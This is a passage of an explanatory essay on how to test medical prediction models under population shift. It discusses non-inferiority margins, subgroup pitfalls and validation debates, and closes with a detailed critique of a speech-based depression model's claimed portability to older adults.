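A margin for AUC doesn't protect a clinic from a shift in everyone's scores, so the tester should also set margins for sensitivity and specificity at the saved threshold, as studies of breast-screening AI do. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a British evaluation whose team chose 5 percentage points instead of the traditional 10, and acknowledged that 5 might still be too large. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the trial's managers also agreed on 5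 points for both measures before the study began. Equal margins can have very different consequences. A 5-point drop in sensitivity means missing five more of every 100 women with cancer, while a 5-point drop in specificity means recalling five more of every 100 women without it.

Even in clinical trials, where non-inferiority tests are familiar, researchers often don't explain the margin. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification in 62 of 114 trials and none in another 24 whose documentation was detailed enough to include one. The rest had too little documentation to tell. Three of the 62 justified the margin by what the trial could detect.

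### Small drops that mislead

#### Errors that offset one another

Suppose a tester tries a depression model on hospital patients who are more severely depressed than the people in the source corpus. Their severity raises the AUC by 0.05, but the speech recogniser makes more errors on their accents, which lowers it by 0.06, so the measured drop is only 0.01. If a family doctor in the same region then uses the model on mildly depressed patients, the gain from severity disappears, but the recogniser's errors still lower the AUC. In the simulation by Nieboer and colleagues, a wider case-mix completely hid a weakened effect. A large corpus doesn't prevent this, because it only measures the misleading total more precisely.

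#### An average that hides a bad age band

British doctors use QRISK3 to predict heart disease and strokes over ten years. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*, tested it on nearly a million people, using a version of AUC for events over time:

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 0.863 | 0.832 |
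| 25 to 44 | 0.765 | 0.740 |
| 45 to 64 | 0.708 | 0.679 |
| 65 to 74 | 0.641 | 0.606 |
| 75 to 84 | 0.613 | 0.590 |

The tool ranks patients less accurately within every age band than it does overall, because the overall figure includes many easy pairs of one older and one younger person. A tester who compared only overall figures could find almost no drop and recommend the tool for a clinic for people over 75, where it ranks patients only a little better than chance.

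The low AUC for the oldest people does not mean that QRISK3's weights are wrong for them. Livingstone and colleagues built a new model from the same inputs, allowing for deaths from other causes, and its AUC was only 0.614 in the oldest women. QRISK3 also overestimated older people's risk. Adding a score for other illnesses to the new model made its predictions for older women much more accurate, but the AUC was still only 0.616.

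#### A subgroup chosen after seeing the results

Suppose a model's true drop is 0.06 in each of ten separate subgroups, and each measured drop has a standard error of 0.04. In a subgroup that the tester chooses beforehand, the chance of measuring no drop, or an improvement, is about 7%. If the tester instead looks through all ten, the chance of finding at least one such subgroup is about 50%, so a claim that "the model is robust in women over 70" is weak evidence of robustness when the subgroup was picked this way.

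Statisticians disagree about whether choosing the subgroup after seeing the results changes the evidence. A measured drop of zero in that subgroup favours "no drop" over a drop of 0.10 by about 23 to 1, and the ratio is the same either way. Mayo criticises the philosophers and psychologist who defend tests based on such ratios for accepting this, because the way the tester searched affects how easily a false claim could pass. A defender could answer that the tester should analyse all ten subgroups together, which would reveal the drop. In both cases, the tester must report how many subgroups there were, and can check the chosen one on new people.

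#### A target that hardly differs in what the model uses

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When its developers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52. The network seems to have relied mostly on patient characteristics and how the hospital handled the patients.

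If the tester tried this network at another hospital with much older patients but the same scanners and habits, the drop might be small. A small drop would be evidence that the network tolerates older patients, but not that it recognises fractures. Before counting a small drop as evidence of robustness, the tester should find out which inputs the model relies on most and check that those inputs, or their relation to the outcome, differ between the two datasets.

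### Fourteen tests of one model

de Winkel and colleagues, who tested a model of recovery after a burst brain aneurysm on 14 studies in turn, show how easily one test could mislead. On the data used to build it, the model had an AUC of 0.77 after correction for overfitting. With a margin of 0.05, the AUC in a new study must be above 0.72. If we ignore the small uncertainty in the source figure, the 95% interval lies clearly above 0.72 in four studies and wholly below it in two. The other eight are inconclusive.

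These six studies differ in how closely their patients resembled the others:

| Study left out | Patients | Membership AUC | AUC (95% interval) | Model-based AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirilazad | 3,552 | 0.82 | 0.76 (0.74–0.78) | 0.77 |
| CONSCIOUS-1 | 413 | 0.80 | 0.78 (0.72–0.83) | 0.76 |
| HHU | 60 | 0.93 | 0.75 (0.59–0.91) | 0.71 |
| ISAT | 2,143 | 0.70 | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.70 |
| Leeds | 117 | 0.69 | 0.66 (0.52–0.79) | 0.76 |
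| IMASH | 327 | 0.79 | 0.52 (0.45–0.59) | 0.78 |

The model ranked patients well in several studies that were very different from the rest. Tirilazad is the best evidence of robustness, because its patients were easy to tell apart from the others and the interval is narrow. But some of that difference may be harmless. The Tirilazad trials recorded no aneurysms in two of the most common locations, which makes their patients easy to recognise but doesn't necessarily make their outcomes harder to predict. HHU had the most unusual patients and a drop of only 0.02, but with 60 patients the true AUC could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

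de Winkel and colleagues name Leeds as the one exception, because its patients were similar to the others and the model still did badly. The Leeds interval includes 0.77, though, so the bad result could be chance. ISAT is a clearer case. Its patients were almost as similar, and its interval excludes anything above 0.71. The ISAT researchers had turned away about 90% of the patients they screened, leaving a group with much the same outlook, and the model-based AUC of 0.70 suggests that they were simply hard to rank. IMASH doesn't fit the pattern either, since its patients were different and the model failed.

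The researchers attribute the drops in Leeds and IMASH to case-mix, but the model-based AUCs are evidence against this. If the model's probabilities had been right, its AUCs there would have been 0.76 and 0.78. Missing data may be part of the explanation. Neither study recorded the size or location of the aneurysm, two of the model's six inputs, so the researchers had to fill them in statistically. Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because a third study, from Chicago, also lacked both inputs, and the model's AUC there was 0.73.

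Some predicted probabilities were also badly wrong even though the AUC fell only slightly. In a registry of 433 patients from Utrecht, the AUC was 0.76, 0.01 below the source figure, but the odds of a poor outcome were about a third of what the model predicted.

### Whether anyone can call a model "validated"

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster and colleagues) argues, for three reasons, that no number of good results justifies calling a model validated.

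Patients differ between places, so a model's performance can vary too. Researchers tested one model for predicting COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its average AUC was 0.77, but the plausible range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87.

Measurements differ too. When 40 clinicians examined women with ovarian tumours, differences between clinicians accounted for about 20% of the variation in recorded hormonal therapy use. A model can even perform worse when measurements are more careful than those in the source data.

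Finally, populations and medicine change over time. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% at the end, when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so someone monitoring only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

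Van Calster and colleagues also object to calling a model validated because the new confidence interval includes the original AUC. This rule gives perverse results in the aneurysm studies. Leeds would pass despite an AUC of 0.66, because its small sample gave a wide interval. SHOP, which had the best result, would fail because its whole interval was above the original 0.77.

Two months earlier, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) had offered an answer in *Targeted validation*. They agree that calling a model "valid" in general is wrong, but hold that it can be "valid for" a stated population, setting and use. Their example is T-MACS, a model that diagnoses heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. For a Manchester hospital that wants to use it, the relevant test is on that hospital's patients. A London hospital needs its own test, and good results from Australia would be little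 help to either.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a model may need no outside test if its developers built it on a large sample of the population that will use it and corrected properly for overfitting. They also question journals that demand an outside test with every new model, since developers may respond by reporting one favourable result. But they recommend a local test before any clinic adopts a model.

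The two positions are closer than they appear from the titles. One test can't establish that a model is "robust to age", because that claim covers every older population. A non-inferiority test can support or fail to support a narrower claim, such as "Among people over 65 whom this clinic records with this app, the AUC is at most 0.05 below the source result." If the clinic's own patients are unavailable, Sperrin and colleagues recommend describing how the tested people differ from them, and reweighting the results where possible.

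Even the narrow claim goes out of date, because a clinic uses a model after the test. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes checking the model's average error as new data arrive and raising an alarm when that average exceeds the source error by too much. The average covers the whole period since the clinic started using the model, so a sudden failure after years of good results could take a while to trigger the alarm.

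## A depression model trained on younger adults and tested on seniors

Ellipsis Health, a San Francisco company, develops software that uses people's speech to estimate how depressed they are. Its researchers ran the test described earlier, in which a model's AUC fell from 0.828 on younger speakers to 0.761 on seniors. They presented the result at a speech-technology conference in 2021 and posted the paper online in December 2024. Rutowski and colleagues conclude that the model has "excellent portability" across age, gender and ethnicity. The paper includes enough detail to check how well the data support this claim.

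### One app, two groups of speakers

People in both groups used an app that asked about topics such as "home life". They answered aloud in their own words and then filled in the PHQ-8, which the researchers scored with the usual cut-off of 10. Ellipsis paid both groups for taking part. The researchers used their own recordings partly to collect both corpora in the same way.

The source corpus has 15,950 sessions. The researchers trained the model on 12,872 of them, from 7,845 people, and kept 3,078 for the reference test. Everyone in the reference test recorded only one session, because anyone who recorded more than once went into the training data. The 161 seniors came through a medical group in Southern California and recorded 687 sessions in all. Most were expected to record one session a week for six weeks.

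A commercial speech recogniser turned the recordings into text, so the model received only words. It is an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. The researchers trained it in three stages:

1. It learned to predict words in general text, such as Wikipedia.
2. It continued this training on transcripts of people using the app, without depression labels.
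3. The researchers added layers that classify a session as depressed or not, and trained the model on the labelled sessions.

The first stage, training on a lot of general text, may help the model work on seniors. From that text, the model can learn that "worn out" and "exhausted" mean much the same, even if the younger speakers used only one of them.

Rutowski and colleagues write that the second stage used their depression "corpora", which could mean that the model had already been trained on the seniors' transcripts. But they also state that they used the senior corpus only for testing, so the plural is probably loose wording.

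The researchers also had a version of the model predict the questionnaire score itself. Its predictions were off by an average of 3.2 points in the reference test, but the researchers give no such figure for the seniors. Readers can't tell from the paper whether the model systematically overestimates or underestimates older people's depression.

### How large the drop could be

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but its counts allow them to be calculated with Hanley and McNeil's formula. The reference test has 653 positive and 2,425 negative sessions, which gives a standard error of 0.010. The senior corpus has 208 positive and 479 negative sessions, which gives a standard error of 0.021. If every session came from a different person, the 95% interval for the drop of 0.067 would run from 0.02 to 0.11.

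The seniors recorded an average of 4.3 sessions each, so this interval is probably too narrow. If we assume a correlation of 0.6 between scores from the same person, the design effect is 3.0 and the interval widens to between −0.01 and 0.14. The interval includes zero whenever the correlation is above about 0.41. Ellipsis could avoid this assumption by running a bootstrap that resamples people.

The drop could therefore be due to chance, but the true drop could also be more than 0.10 under either calculation. A tester who had set the largest acceptable drop at 0.05, or even 0.10, could not have concluded that the model met that limit.

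### Half of the sessions came from people aged 65 or under

Rutowski and colleagues also report the AUC by age:

| Age | Source sessions | Source AUC | Senior-corpus sessions | Senior-corpus AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 25 | 853 | 0.829 | 12 | 1.000 |
| 26 to 35 | 1,393 | 0.825 | 17 | 0.984 |
| 36 to 45 | 514 | 0.820 | 41 | 0.796 |
| 46 to 65 | 288 | 0.813 | 289 | 0.782 |
| Over 65 | 23 | 0.733 | 328 | 0.688 |

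Of the 687 sessions in the "senior" corpus, 359 came from people aged 65 or under, including 70 from people aged 45 or under. The AUC of 0.761 covers all 687 sessions. For people over 65, the AUC was 0.688, which is 0.140 below the reference result and about twice the drop the researchers emphasise.

The study doesn't report how many sessions in each age band were positive. Assuming 30% in every band, the intervals are roughly:

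| Comparison | Drop | If all sessions were independent | If one person's scores correlate at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reference test to whole senior corpus | 0.067 | 0.02 to 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.14 |
| Whole reference test to seniors over 65 | 0.140 | 0.07 to 0.21 | 0.03 to 0.25 |
| Ages 46 to 65, source to senior corpus | 0.031 | −0.06 to 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.15 |

The drop among people over 65 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 20% of their sessions were positive and their scores correlated at 0.6, the interval for the drop would start just above zero.

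Both corpora include people aged 46 to 65 and people over 65. Among those aged 46 to 65, the AUC is 0.031 lower in the senior corpus than in the source corpus. Within the senior corpus, it is 0.094 lower for people over 65 than for those aged 46 to 65. Differences between the corpora can't explain this larger gap, because both groups come from the same corpus. This suggests that something about being over 65 matters more than how the researchers collected the data.

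Middle age doesn't seem to reduce the model's performance, since the AUC in the source corpus barely changes between ages 18 and 65. Lu, Harati and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening*, tested a similar Ellipsis model on the same reference sessions and got much the same result, with AUCs of 0.828 at ages 18 to 25 and 0.819 at 46 to 65.

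But the comparison is weak in three of its four cells. The source corpus has only 23 sessions from people over 65, so the true AUC for that group could be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1, although it was measured at 0.733. The difference of 0.094 within the senior corpus has an interval of 0.00 to 0.18 if the sessions are independent and −0.06 to 0.25 if they are correlated. The band from 46 to 65 is also wide, so the source speakers in it may mostly be in their late forties and the seniors in their sixties, in which case some of the 0.031 is an effect of age too.

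#### Why the over-65s might be harder

Rutowski and colleagues suggest that the model may fit older people less well, or that the speech recogniser may make more mistakes on their voices. Older people's depression may also be milder. In *Feasibility of a Machine Learning-Based Smartphone Application in Detecting Depression and Anxiety*, Lin, Nazreen and colleagues (2022) studied patients who seem to come from the same medical group. (This is not the Lin team that tested Mandarin speakers.) Among patients with a history of depression, the average PHQ-8 score at the first session was 9.8 for people under 60, 7.1 for those aged 60 to 70 and 6.3 for those over 70.

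A milder mix of cases would lower any model's AUC. The researchers could find out how much of the decline this explains by calculating a model-based AUC for each age band.

The problem could also lie in the questionnaire. In *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) ran another company's voice model unchanged on pregnant women. Its AUC was 0.51 against the PHQ-8 but 0.65 against a questionnaire with fewer questions about physical symptoms. Illness in old age could make PHQ-8 scores less accurate as a measure of depression in the same way as pregnancy.

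### The seniors whose scores stayed on one side of the cut-off

Rutowski and colleagues divided the 161 seniors by whether their questionnaire results ever switched between positive and negative. For the 119 whose results never switched, the drop "nearly disappeared", with an AUC of 0.82, about the same as for the younger speakers. For the 42 whose results did switch, the AUC was 0.61.

This is weaker evidence of portability than it looks, because the researchers used the outcome to select participants. Someone whose score drifts between 8 and 12 will probably cross the cut-off within six weeks, and is harder for any model to classify than someone who always scores 2 or always scores 18. Removing the people who crossed leaves fewer borderline cases, which raises the AUC even if the model is no better suited to older people. The researchers also say they found the pattern in the results, so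 they defined the subgroup after the fact.

The reference test still contains its borderline cases, because its speakers recorded only one session each and nobody knows which of them would have crossed the cutoff in another. Leaving out the seniors who crossed it raised the AUC by about 0.06. If the same filter raised the source AUC by as much, to about 0.89, the drop for seniors would again be about 0.07.

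Ellipsis had the data for a fairer comparison. The training set included 526 people with sessions of both kinds and many others who recorded more than once. The researchers could have held some of these repeat speakers out of training and filtered them in the same way as the seniors. As a quicker check that needs no retraining, they could remove every session with a score close to 10 from both corpora and recalculate the drop.

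#### A probable mix-up about who talked more

The paper reports that consistent seniors averaged 3.8 responses per session and inconsistent ones 5.5, and concludes that the consistent seniors were more concise. But it also reports an average of 6.1 for the seniors as a whole, and two groups averaging 3.8 and 5.5 can't have a combined average of 6.1.

The figures do fit the number of sessions per person. If 119 people averaged 3.8 sessions each and 42 people averaged 5.5, the total is 683, close to the 687 in the corpus. The researchers probably mislabeled the session counts. If so, the consistent people may not have been concise. They recorded fewer sessions, so their scores had fewer chances to cross the cut-off, and anyone who recorded only once was automatically consistent.

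#### What the 0.61 may mean for monitoring

A clinic could not use this split to decide whose results to trust, because it would first need several weeks of questionnaires. But the low AUC for the changeable group matters for monitoring patients over time, because these are the patients whose bad weeks the model would have to tell from their good ones. A model could do well on everyone else by picking up lasting circumstances, such as loneliness or a long illness, that make a person more likely to be depressed in every session. Such a model would give the same person similar scores in good and bad weeks.

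The AUC of 0.61 is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the AUC also includes comparisons between sessions from different people. Comparing only sessions from the same person would test the explanation directly.

### What else differed between the corpora

The two collections used the same app and questionnaire, but they differed more than the paper suggests. A later Ellipsis paper, *Toward Corpus Size Requirements for Training and Evaluating Depression Risk Models* (2025), describes a senior corpus from the same kind of community and mentions that its participants used different devices from the younger speakers. The seniors also met study staff in person for instructions and signed up for six sessions, while the younger speakers could choose whether to record again.

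#### Shorter sessions

The younger speakers' sessions averaged about 800 words and the seniors' about 450. Shorter sessions could lower the AUC at any age. In *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (2025, first presented in 2019), Rutowski, Harati and colleagues cut off younger people's transcripts at different lengths and measured the AUC at each. With a model similar to the one in the portability test, the AUC was still rising at 800 words and seemed to level off at around 1,000.

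The seniors' one advantage was that they gave more responses per session, about six instead of four or five. The same study found that several short answers are more useful than fewer long ones with the same total number of words. The net effect is unknown, but the researchers could already measure it by cutting the reference sessions to about 450 words and testing the model on them again. If the AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.80, for example, session length could explain nearly half of the drop seen in seniors.

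Whether this counts as an effect of age depends on why the sessions were shorter. If older people simply say less to an app, a clinic will have the same problem. If the instructions or the repeated sessions led them to say less, a clinic could fix it by asking patients to say more.

#### A history of depression

Lin and colleagues recruited 240 people with a documented history of depression in the previous two years and 23 without one, all from Desert Oasis Healthcare, a medical group in California's Coachella Valley. Ellipsis probably recruited the seniors in the earlier paper in the same way. If so, most of them had recently been depressed, which would explain why 30% of their sessions were positive, a high rate for their age.

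It also changes the model's task. In the source corpus, many of the people below the cut-off may never have been depressed. Most of the seniors below it would have recently recovered or be having a better month. They may still talk about the same troubles, which would make them harder to separate from people who are depressed now. This could explain some of the drop, and the model might do better in an ordinary group of older people.

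Other recruitment rules probably made the test easier. Lin and colleagues excluded people with severe cognitive deficits, Parkinson's disease or speech problems after a recent stroke, and required participants to have a smartphone. They also removed 188 sessions with fewer than 14 words. A clinic would get no prediction for patients who say that little, and some of them may say little because they are depressed. The oldest participant was 73, younger than the average person in the Korean speech study, so the result provides no evidence about people in their eighties.

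#### Gender and ethnicity

The claim that the model is portable across gender and ethnicity has much less support than the claim about age. Women made up 59% of the source corpus and 62% of the senior corpus, so the mix of men and women hardly changed. In the reference test, the AUC was almost the same for women (0.827) and men (0.825). Among the seniors, it was 0.784 for women and 0.752 for men, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

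Ellipsis recorded ethnicity only in the source corpus. The researchers compared the AUC across nine groups in the reference test, and it ranged from 0.788 for Hispanic speakers to 0.892 for South Asian speakers, of whom there were only 58. The training data had a similar ethnic mix, so there was no shift to test. The comparison can identify groups within the source population for whom the model works badly, but it doesn't show how the model would perform in, say, a mostly Hispanic community with different accents and a different attitude to talking about depression.

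Lu and colleagues had made this point about their own results. They called it a limitation that their subgroups all came from one matched collection, and they called for tests on corpora with large demographic differences. The senior corpus let Ellipsis run such a test for age, but not for ethnicity.

### In the developers' favour

Despite these problems, the study did several things that most don't. The researchers tested the unchanged model on a second population and tried to collect both corpora in the same way. They published the age table that shows the weakest result and acknowledged in their conclusion that performance declines with age. They also named speech recognition, stigma, other illnesses and devices as possible influences on portability.

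The corpus is also large for this field. Martínez-Nicolás, Criado and colleagues (2025), in *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults*, reviewed 16 studies that used the sound of the voice and found that small samples were a common weakness. In one, only four of the 32 participants were depressed.

An AUC of 0.76 in a group that differs so much in age, health and recent history is evidence that the words younger people use when they are depressed carry over to older people. If the model had relied on talk about jobs and childcare, it would probably have done much worse. The evidence suggests that the model is somewhat portable, with a clear decline in performance after 65, and that "excellent" fits only the result for the filtered group.

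### A newer model on many of the same seniors

The 2022 study by Lin and colleagues tested an LSTM and a newer model on 263 patients with a mean age of about 63, using the same app, six weekly sessions and questionnaire as the earlier study. Its participants almost certainly include the earlier ones, so it isn't an independent confirmation. The researchers write that they had already reported the LSTM's performance on "the current study population", citing their earlier work. The 161 seniors were probably the people who had joined by the time of the first paper.

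The newer model is a Transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, which relates every word in a passage directly to the others. These are the AUCs for depression, with the LSTM's source figure taken from the 2021 paper:

| | Younger speakers | Seniors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Transformer | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The Transformer performs better in both populations by a similar amount, so a clinic should prefer it, but these figures are not evidence of effective robustness.

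The seniors' figures cover only each person's first session, which avoids the problem of repeated recordings. This restriction may also be why the LSTM's result is higher than the 0.761 in the earlier paper, although the group had grown as well.

#### An interval that looks too narrow

Lin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.797 to 0.846 for the Transformer's AUC on seniors. The predictive values they report imply that about 74 of the 263 people were positive. From those numbers, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of about 0.76 to 0.88, more than twice as wide. The published interval is close to what the formula would give if all 1,308 sessions in the study came from different people. Perhaps the researchers calculated the interval, or the AUC itself, from every session instead of only each person's first.

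Lin and colleagues call a model portable if its AUC on a new population is within 10% of its AUC on the old one. For the Transformer, that allows a drop of 0.085, from 0.85 to 0.765. They don't explain why a loss of that size would be acceptable, and they apply the rule only to the point estimate. With the wider interval, the true drop could be as large as about 0.10, so a non-inferiority test using their margin would narrowly fail.

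Whether a model passes the same rule can depend on the group. The LSTM's 0.761 in the first paper would pass because it is 8% below its source result, but its 0.688 for people over 65 would fail because it is 17% below. According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, performance was high for seniors as well as for younger people, but none of the paper's tables gives an AUC by age, so it is unclear whether the Transformer reduced the decline after 65.

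All the researchers worked for Ellipsis, which paid for the study. They also say the recordings "helped train future models". Any later Ellipsis model may therefore have been trained on these seniors' recordings, so testing it would require recordings from different people.

### Calls to a health plan

The third study, *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025), has new participants and a wider range of ages, from 18 to 98. It used 2,007 recorded telephone calls between case managers and members of a US health plan. During each call, the case manager read out the depression questionnaire. Ellipsis staff removed that part from the transcript and covered it with noise in the recording, and a model then estimated the questionnaire score from the rest of the conversation.

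This model, which differs from both earlier ones, combines a network that analyses the sound of the member's voice with one that analyses the transcript. The researchers randomly divided the calls into a development set of 1,336 and a blind set of 671. They used the development set, with its questionnaire scores, to adjust the model's settings and decide how much weight to give each network. The health plan withheld the scores for the blind set until Ellipsis had submitted its predictions, so nobody could tune the model to those calls.

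The AUC was 0.83 on the development set and 0.81 on the blind set. The small difference shows that the researchers did not overfit the development calls, but it does not measure how well the model transfers to a new population, because both sets came from the same one. The blind test measures how well the model works on new members of a health plan after Ellipsis has adapted it to that plan's calls.

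#### Results by age

The paper's subgroup AUCs are unusable. In the blind set, the AUC is 0.81 for all three age bands, both sexes, both types of call and all four levels of social vulnerability. One of these groups has only 51 people, which would give its AUC a standard error of about 0.06, so eleven identical results are not believable. It looks as though someone copied the overall figure into every column.

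The other two measures do vary. The concordance correlation coefficient measures how closely predicted scores match the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match, and it penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low. The average error is in points on the 24-point questionnaire:

| Blind set | People | Concordance | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or under | 183 | 0.57 | 3.9 |
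| 40 to 64 | 344 | 0.47 | 4.3 |
| 65 or over | 144 | 0.61 | 3.6 |

The oldest group has the best result on both measures. If the concordance coefficient behaves roughly like an ordinary correlation, its interval for the 144 older people is about 0.50 to 0.70, so their depression may not be easier to predict than the youngest group's. But this model shows no sign of the LSTM's decline after 65. In the development set, concordance was also about the same at every age, between 0.55 and 0.58.

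This doesn't contradict the earlier result. The development set included 336 people aged 65 or over, so the researchers had adjusted the model on older speakers. The model also used the sound of the voice, and its data came from calls with a real person, most of them about mental health. Any of these differences could have removed the decline.

The conversation may also have contained clues to the member's questionnaire score. The network that processes transcripts received the case manager's words as well as the member's. A case manager who has just heard a high score may start talking about therapy or medication, and cutting out the questionnaire would not remove that. The researchers also acknowledge that errors in separating the two speakers affected how the questionnaire was removed. If such clues raised the results, they probably did so at every age, and the model would do worse in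 a clinic where nobody had asked the questions first.

The health-plan study gives a clinic reason to expect that a model of this kind can work for older people after its developers adapt it with labelled local calls from people of all ages. It can't show how well the model would have worked without that step. Ellipsis could find out by running the version from before the adaptation on the same 671 blind calls and comparing the two versions' results separately for people over 65. The difference would show how much of the good result depended on the local data.
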